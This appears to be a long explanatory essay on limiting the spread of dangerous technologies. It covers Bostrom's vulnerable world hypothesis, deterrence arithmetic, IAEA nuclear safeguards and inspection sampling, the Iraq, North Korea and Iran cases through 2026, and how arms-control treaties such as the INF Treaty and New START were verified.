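# Preventing the spread of dangerous technologies without mass surveillance: treaties, supply controls and compute governance

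## The case for surveillance and the alternatives to it

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to more states, groups or individuals. In nuclear policy, the word means more countries acquiring atomic weapons, but officials and researchers now also use it for biological weapons and for the computer chips that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments try to slow proliferation mainly by agreeing to treaties with inspections, licensing exports of sensitive goods, and guarding or destroying dangerous stocks. Their task is harder because most of these technologies are dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a government that wants the electricity has to accept some of the risk.

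These measures focus on things, places and sales. An influential philosophical argument is that this would not be enough for some possible technologies, and that only closely watching everyone could then keep people safe.

### The vulnerable world argument

The argument for surveillance comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

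To illustrate such a technology, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Keeping these "easy nukes" secret would fail because other physicists would find the same effect, and a sudden ban on physics would make the excluded students wonder why. Confiscation would fail because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments would turn to paid informants, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after losing a few cities, while in his pessimistic one, law and order would break down entirely.

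Bostrom's general hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop a small group from breaking the law, even to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when cooperation conflicts with their vital security interests. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

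Bostrom argues for preventive policing good enough to stop any small group before it acts, and global governance strong enough to bind states, because he finds the alternatives inadequate. Halting all invention is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work. Limiting access to materials works well against some threats but fails where the ingredients are already common. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If every order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers removes only some 5 to 10 per cent of the risk, since a halving is 0.3 of an order of magnitude and the range spans perhaps three to six.

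Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Cost is also becoming a weaker obstacle, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires once AI does the monitoring. Bostrom also argues that a state might have to build the system before a threat appears and leave it mostly idle, because building it takes years, whereas a blogger might publish a deadly method with hours or days of warning.

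He offers the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance that others may outweigh, and does not claim that all this would be desirable on balance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics have often missed these qualifications. A reader commenting on one critical essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, made what seems the most useful observation about the argument's structure: anyone who stipulates a technology that devastates civilisation by default, and that many people can use, has already stipulated that protective equipment and restricted supplies have failed. The need for something like mass surveillance then follows almost by definition. It remains an empirical question how many real technologies fit the description and how long the others can be kept from fitting it.

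### Individuals and rival states

Bostrom's hypothesis covers several dangers, two of which bear directly on proliferation. In a "Type-1" vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups to threaten civilisation. How easy it must be depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could in that time make a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last long.

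In a "Type-2a" vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a destructive capability, even if none of them are fanatics. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. Whichever side fired first might then come through relatively unscathed, and fear that the other would strike first could push either side into war.

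Watching citizens does little to reduce the danger from rival states. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would calm them and thinks it might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with a firm grip on their own populations. Inspection and bargaining suit states better, because states are few, they can sign agreements, and their weapons programmes usually need large sites and many staff. Individuals may number in the billions and can't be bound by treaties in the same way, so a government has to restrict what they can obtain or control the people themselves. The two problems overlap when one country declines to police a technology that its residents could use against everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

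Nuclear weapons show how much depends on the materials. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) recalls that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium. Yet Bostrom counts only nine nuclear-armed states and knows of no private group that has ever had a bomb. Scarce material has cut the number of capable actors by many orders of magnitude, from millions to a handful, and by Bostrom's own arithmetic reductions of that size are the ones that matter.

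### Replies to Bostrom

Only some of the people willing to kill on a large scale belong to the apocalyptic residual. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates groups that would use mass killing as a means to some other goal from groups that want it for its own sake. Governments can negotiate with the first kind, and a partial concession may remove its reason to attack. Negotiation is useless with a cult that wants the world to end, but such cults are rarer, and probably less competent and less well connected. History gives some support to this view, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and neither caused mass deaths with them. But the task was difficult, so their failure is weak evidence about a world where it is easy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is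 beyond deterrence. In a population of eight billion, that makes over 8,000 people, which is far too many if each could destroy a city.

The size of this group may depend on how governments behave. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The novel suggests a mechanism but isn't evidence of how strong it is, and if halving the residual lowers the risk only a little, doubling it should also raise the risk only a little. Ćirković's other proposal, to map possible technologies in advance and steer away from the dangerous ones, would help with either problem if anyone could do it reliably.

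The strongest objection concerns the people who would run the system. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold: the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government with total surveillance would have every reason to use it against opponents, and no outside power could stop it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether security measures taken in humanity's name would instead serve a dominant set of interests, and warn that a global security elite could end up running them within existing international hierarchies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance as a mechanism that could lock in one set of values for a very long time, but also as a possible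 way to catch bioterrorists and coup plotters.

Bostrom concedes most of this, and himself uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system built in advance. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and that safeguards could require several independent parties to consent before anyone looked at the data. Nielsen hopes for something stronger, a "provably beneficial surveillance" that protects liberty by design. Neither can point to a working example at anything near the necessary scale.

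Other critics would rather make attacks harmless. Cheap vaccines or better masks could blunt an engineered pandemic without surveillance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that defence should "armor the sheep" more than it hunts wolves, partly because universal surveillance would need a hegemon to run it. But defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers too much to expect. Deployment also favours the attacker, who needs to use a pathogen only once, in one place, while the vaccine has to reach nearly everyone.

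### What each kind of control observes

Several narrower controls lie between total surveillance and trust in good defences. They are easiest to tell apart by what the authorities look at.

Surveillance is the continuous or general observation of people's activities and communications, whether or not they handle anything dangerous. Verification checks a specific claim of compliance by agreed means, such as declarations, inspections or sensors. A verifier looks at sites, materials and records, and the inspected party knows roughly what the verifier will see. Supply control restricts who can obtain the materials, equipment or services that a dangerous project needs. Regulators observe transactions, including who is buying what and for which stated purpose. Both verification and supply control depend on finding a control point, which is a scarce item, supplier or site that a dangerous project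 must use and a government can control. Plutonium is a control point, but the window glass in Bostrom's thought experiment is too common to be one.

In practice, the alternatives to surveillance can involve some surveillance themselves. A supplier who checks customers collects information about them, and a laboratory that vets its staff may look into their private lives. Satellites that search for hidden weapons plants also photograph everything else. Most importantly, a supply control becomes more like surveillance as the item it covers becomes more common. Licensing a machine that a few dozen companies buy affects only those companies, but the same rule applied to batteries would record the purchases of the whole population, and enforcing it would mean searching homes. In the "easy nukes" story, a ban on materials turns into surveillance in this way.

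### When detection deters

Verification and supply controls do much of their work by making cheating a bad bargain. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *F* for the penalty and *G* for the gain that the cheat expects. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 million by selling restricted machine tools to a weapons programme, and exposure would cost it $10 million in fines and lost business. If the authorities catch one such sale in ten, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the sale is worth the risk. To deter it, a government can either carry out enough checks to catch more than one sale in five or raise the penalty. If exposure cost the company $40 million, catching one sale in ten would be enough, because the expected penalty would be $4 million.

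In this example the company keeps its $2 million even when the authorities find out. If they find out in time to block the sale, the company profits only when it escapes notice, and its expected gain shrinks to (1 − *p*) × *G*. This makes little difference to the company, since the break-even point falls only from 20 per cent to about 17. It matters much more to a government that values a bomb exactly as much as it fears the penalty. Early detection deters such a government once the chance of discovery passes one half, whereas late detection never could, because even certain discovery would leave it no worse off than before.

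Deterrence does not work on someone who does not care about punishment. For a person who expects to die in the attack, *F* is zero, so *p* × *F* is zero however good the detectives are. Bostrom likewise writes that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. Detection can still help by stopping the attack, but it has to succeed almost every time. If the police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 independent plots, the chance that they stop all of them is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). With only five plots, it is 95 per cent. Limiting the number of people who can attempt an attack may therefore prevent more attacks than further improving policing, provided that a control point exists.

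### Three tests

For any proposed surveillance, Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent behaviour. With some adjustment, these questions also apply to the narrower controls.

*Coverage* is how many of the routes to a dangerous capability a control closes or watches. A perfect check on one material achieves little if another material works equally well, or if a smuggler can supply the first. *Warning* is the time between detection and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. The deterrence calculations show that it determines whether the authorities can stop a project after discovering it. *Exposure* is how much of ordinary life the authorities see in the process, including the lives of people who have nothing to do with the technology.

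The High-tech Panopticon would do very well on coverage and warning, if it worked, but as badly as possible on exposure. Inspectors who count plutonium at declared plants are nearly the opposite. They see almost nothing of life outside those plants, which also means they can miss a plant that nobody has declared.

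## Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material

The inspectors who count plutonium work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The agency uses a system of checks, called safeguards, to look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Almost every country has joined the treaty, so safeguards are the longest and largest test of whether governments can control a dangerous technology by monitoring a material.

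### Why every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium

An atomic bomb releases its energy through a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus emits neutrons that split others. Very few substances can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The only one that occurs in nature in useful amounts is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and stifles the reaction. A bomb-maker therefore has to enrich the uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, usually to about 90 per cent. Chemistry cannot easily separate two forms of the same element, so enrichment plants use their difference in mass, which is about 1 per cent, typically by spinning uranium gas in hundreds or thousands of centrifuges.

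The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To extract it, the operator has to dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding, a process called reprocessing. A bomb could also use uranium-233, which the IAEA safeguards too, but no country has based an arsenal on it. Explosives, electronics and design knowledge are much easier to get, so controls focus on these materials.

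The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, but they are not the minimum a bomb could need. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less.

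Each material also has a timeliness goal, which is the longest that a diversion of one significant quantity should go unnoticed. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these goals are based on the principle that detection should take about as long as turning the material into bomb components. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, rehearsed with substitute materials and tested the rest of the device. On those assumptions, it estimates that turning metal into components would take only seven to ten days. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the work between two monthly inspections, and inspectors would detect the diversion too late to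 stop it.

### From declaration to conclusion

Suppose a country stores 300 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. Before inspectors arrive, the government gives the IAEA the building's design and a list of its contents, and it reports every later delivery and shipment. Inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches the design, because an extra door or pipe could be used to remove material. They then compare the operator's ledger with the government's reports and count the cans.

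A correctly labelled can may not contain the declared material, so inspectors also measure a random selection of cans. A gamma-ray detector identifies plutonium by the energies of the radiation it emits, a neutron counter helps determine how much there is, and a scale gives the total weight. For greater precision, inspectors send small samples to a laboratory. They then compare each measurement with the operator's declared value, as *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes, and investigate any difference above a set threshold. Most such differences have innocent causes, such as a copying error or a badly calibrated instrument.

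Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. They can close a can or a vault with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace, while cameras record the places material would have to pass through to leave. As long as the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors can rely on their previous measurements. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if inspectors lose it, they have to measure the stock again. The only people the cameras film are those who work around the material.

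At the end of the year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about the country, in the simplest case that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If material is missing, the IAEA does not have to establish why. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* stresses that the stated objective of safeguards is to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so a finding of non-compliance does not prove that a secret weapons programme exists.

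### How many items to check

Measuring all 300 cans would be slow, and the inspectors have other stores to visit. Let *N* be the number of cans, *d* the number that the operator has emptied and refilled with something harmless, and *n* the number that inspectors measure. The chance that a particular fake escapes the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all of them escape is therefore roughly (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. Setting this equal to *β*, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for *n* gives

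*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

The significant quantity determines *d*. At 1 kg a can, an operator who wants 8 kg has to empty eight cans. If the IAEA accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the theft, *β* is 0.1, its eighth root is about 0.75, and *n* is 300 × 0.25, or about 75. Checking a quarter of the store therefore gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by the IAEA analysts Krieger and Burr, examines how this approximation differs from the exact calculation. The difference here is slight. Measuring 75 cans in fact leaves a 9.7 per cent chance of missing all eight fakes, because each genuine can that inspectors set aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be fake.

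Inspectors have to check more cans when each one holds more material. With 4 kg in each can, the operator needs to empty only two, and inspectors would have to check about 205 of the 300. Real containers also vary in how much they hold. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes material from as few items as possible by choosing the fullest ones. A sample size based on the average can would then be too small.

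An operator could instead take about 27 g from each of the 300 cans. Any can the inspectors picked would then be short, but a rough measurement might not detect that 2.7 per cent was missing. The IAEA guards against both methods by combining quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

Under the earlier deterrence calculation, a 90 per cent chance of early discovery would deter even a government that valued the bomb several times as much as it feared the penalty. But the chance is 90 per cent only for material in the store, and only if the operator cannot predict which cans the inspectors will choose.

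### Material unaccounted for

Counting works for cans and fuel rods. It works much less well in reprocessing and enrichment plants, where the material flows through pipes as a liquid or gas. There, the operator closes the books at intervals and calculates the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that begins with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If its operators measure only 117 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. The unaccounted-for amount is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken any material, and it can be negative.

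The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. A large reprocessing plant, such as the one Japan has built at Rokkasho, is meant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent in measuring that flow is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the standard error, and the IAEA wants a false alarm in only 5 per cent of years when nothing is taken, the operator would have to take about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before the test had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft.

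Balancing the accounts every month helps, since 1 per cent of a month's flow is less than 7 kg. But a patient operator could take a little each month. Over a year, the monthly errors would partly cancel if they were independent, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. If they all came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would add up to 80 kg again. Inspectors also need to know how large the errors normally are, which they estimate from past measurements of the same items by both them and the operator. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) examines how much having few of these paired measurements weakens the result.

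At a large plant of this kind, accountancy alone cannot show that less than a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing, so the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and its own sensors on tanks and pipes. An operator who wanted to exploit the measurement error would then also have to get the plutonium out of the building unseen.

### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

The worst failure of safeguards came from undeclared activity rather than measurement error. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of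 the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to make a bomb from its declared fuel before the next inspection could reveal the loss.

The IAEA's accounts had been correct but covered only what Iraq declared. The agreement with Iraq allowed "special inspections" at other places, but the IAEA had almost never used them.

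The IAEA tried a different approach in North Korea the following year. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA laboratories tested samples of the plutonium and its waste, along with dust from the equipment. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations over about three years, and the composition of the waste did not match that of the plutonium. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it declared, although the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

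The IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that it thought held the missing waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactors, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

These two cases led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country can add to its basic safeguards agreement. The government has to declare more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect particles, as the IAEA has done since the mid-1990s. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle too small to see. Because it is very hard to clean away every particle, even a few specks of highly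 enriched uranium can cast doubt on a plant's claim that it makes only reactor fuel.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace how the IAEA moved through these reforms towards the State-level concept, in which it assesses a country's nuclear activities as a whole. By about 2020, the IAEA counted 136 countries with an Additional Protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The protocol lets inspectors see more of a country's industry and research, but still very little of people's private lives. Its main weakness is that it is voluntary, and a government can stop applying it, as Iran did.

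### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, after the exposure of a secret enrichment plant, but never ratified it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), and inspectors lost access at the same time to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then, the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has. It continued to inspect the declared enrichment plants, and saw Iran become the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

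Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs very little further work to reach 90 per cent, the level usually associated with weapons. Natural uranium contains about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and centrifuges enrich it by removing them. At 60 per cent, fewer than one remains for each atom of uranium-235. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The estimated stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

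Iran denies that it meant to use the material in weapons, but this is disputed. An IAEA assessment of May 2025 found that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible indications that such a programme was still going on, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June.

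Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and, by the end of the month, withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, but none of the bombed sites.

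On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA halted all its inspections there for a second time. Inspections resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power station, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, but by November they had visited no other site since the attack. They had never seen the new plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

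The IAEA and Iran explain the loss of access differently. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and does not deny that it twice stopped work because of them. But it objects that Iran has since supplied no report on the bombed sites or the material in them, and maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement or make cooperation depend on the removal of threats. It has offered to negotiate how inspectors would enter the damaged sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany also cite the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle remains.

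Iran blames the attackers, and told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its law suspending cooperation cited the agency's failure to condemn the bombing, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the board on the first day of the attacks that nuclear facilities should never be targets. In November 2026, Iran said that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear sites, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. It also worried about confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*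 (2026).

The IAEA seems to have the better legal case, since the NPT would mean little if each member could decide when it was safe enough to be inspected. The visits to undamaged sites also show that Iran could admit inspectors when it chose to. But Iran has reason to worry about confidentiality, because an accurate inventory would show where the uranium is, and the countries that most want that information have bombed Iran twice. Safeguards work best when a state becomes safer by proving its innocence, and Iran's leaders have little reason to believe that Iran would.

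### Detecting diversion and compelling access

IAEA inspectors can discover that material is missing or that a government is refusing them access, but they cannot force their way in. If the IAEA's board finds a country in non-compliance, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. In the deterrence calculation, the IAEA's work raises *p*, the chance of detection, and governments decide *F*, the penalty.

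The IAEA's board was slow to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025 but put off the report at one meeting after another to give Iran time to cooperate. Four Western powers listed these delays in a joint statement asking the board to act, which the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and because both can veto Security Council action, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes such action as unlikely. A similar report in 2006 had led the council to impose several rounds of sanctions. Those sanctions were suspended under a nuclear deal in 2015 and came back into force in September 2025, but Iran did not reopen the bombed sites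 to inspectors.

Safeguards have still given some warning, because Iran could not shut inspectors out in secret. Every government has known since the summer of 2025 that nobody is checking the stockpile, but they do not know whether anything has happened to it. The agency and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of the uranium was intact, as Reuters reported in ThePrint, and satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of it, but not what the vehicles carried. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said only that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By then inspectors had not checked the material for seventeen months, although the timeliness goal for it is one month.

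Even with full access, inspectors would need time to find and measure the uranium again, as some of it may be under rubble or in damaged containers. About 42 kg of the 60 per cent material contains one significant quantity. If that much were missing from the 440.9 kg, Iran could say that the bombs had scattered it, and the inspectors might be unable to disprove it.

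## Inspecting weapons and factories without exposing secrets

Iran's fear that an accurate inventory would help its enemies find targets has many precedents. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such fears are the main reason rival states seldom limit their weapons by treaty, even though both sides would gain from keeping the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation is that each side suspects the other of planning to cheat. A state can settle that suspicion by allowing inspections, but it has much less control over what else the inspectors see. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how the base works and how to attack it.

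### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that wants to watch it. In the terms of the earlier deterrence calculation, the bargain puts two limits on *p*, the chance of detection. It has to be high enough that cheating does not pay. But the monitoring that produces it must not give the rival so much military information that attacking, or building up its own forces, becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. The two sides can make a deal only if

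lowest *p* that deters cheating ≤ highest *p* that the inspected state can safely allow

Suppose that deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any inspections that give more than a 40 per cent chance would expose the host to attack. Then no set of inspection rules can satisfy both states. If satellites and spies already provide a 60 per cent chance, the states can do without inspections.

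In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the victim would learn of any cheating as soon as it began, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why agreements are rare.

Iraq is the clearest historical case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes, also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal laboratories. Inspectors needed access to the office and the palaces while the United States was trying to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior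 American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. A British minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and exposing it might have made the French doubt Britain's promise to defend France. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, but they could rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance because a battleship takes years to build in an open dockyard.

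The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how better inspection rules can save an agreement. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. It later proposed continuously monitoring only one missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

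The American think tank NIPP (2026) instead blames the rivals' intentions, arguing that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. This explains some failures but fits the INF case less well, since the same two rivals rejected one inspection scheme and accepted another. However, the Soviet leadership had changed in between, and according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

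### Telling weapons from civilian goods

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to see.

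| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict where inspectors go |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: agreements on narrow activities, often with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since about 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

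Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Spacecraft are harder to inspect. A vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so when the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. By then satellites also guided conventional forces and carried commercial traffic, and American officials thought that letting Soviet inspectors examine them would reveal too much.

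The two studies give different reasons why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe find that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but that military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on open pads. Better satellites and this separation probably both helped, which suggests that governments can sometimes make verification easier by keeping weapons visibly separate from civilian equipment.

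The classification is less decisive where agreements exist but work badly. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify it properly, even though nearly every country has joined. A theory that can count both a missing treaty and a weak one as successes is harder to refute. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the most difficult group, and suggest that states would do better to regulate one another's behaviour than to limit the technology.

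### How New START counted warheads

Long-range missiles should be among the easiest weapons to inspect, and experience under the New START treaty supported this for about nine years. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

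Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations and technical details. Every missile and bomber had a serial number, called a unique identifier, and the owner had to report when it moved. The Congressional Research Service report *The New START Treaty* explains how these rules made it harder to hide spare missiles. Inspectors at a base could read the serial numbers and compare them with the list. An unlisted missile would be evidence of a violation, even if the total at the base was correct.

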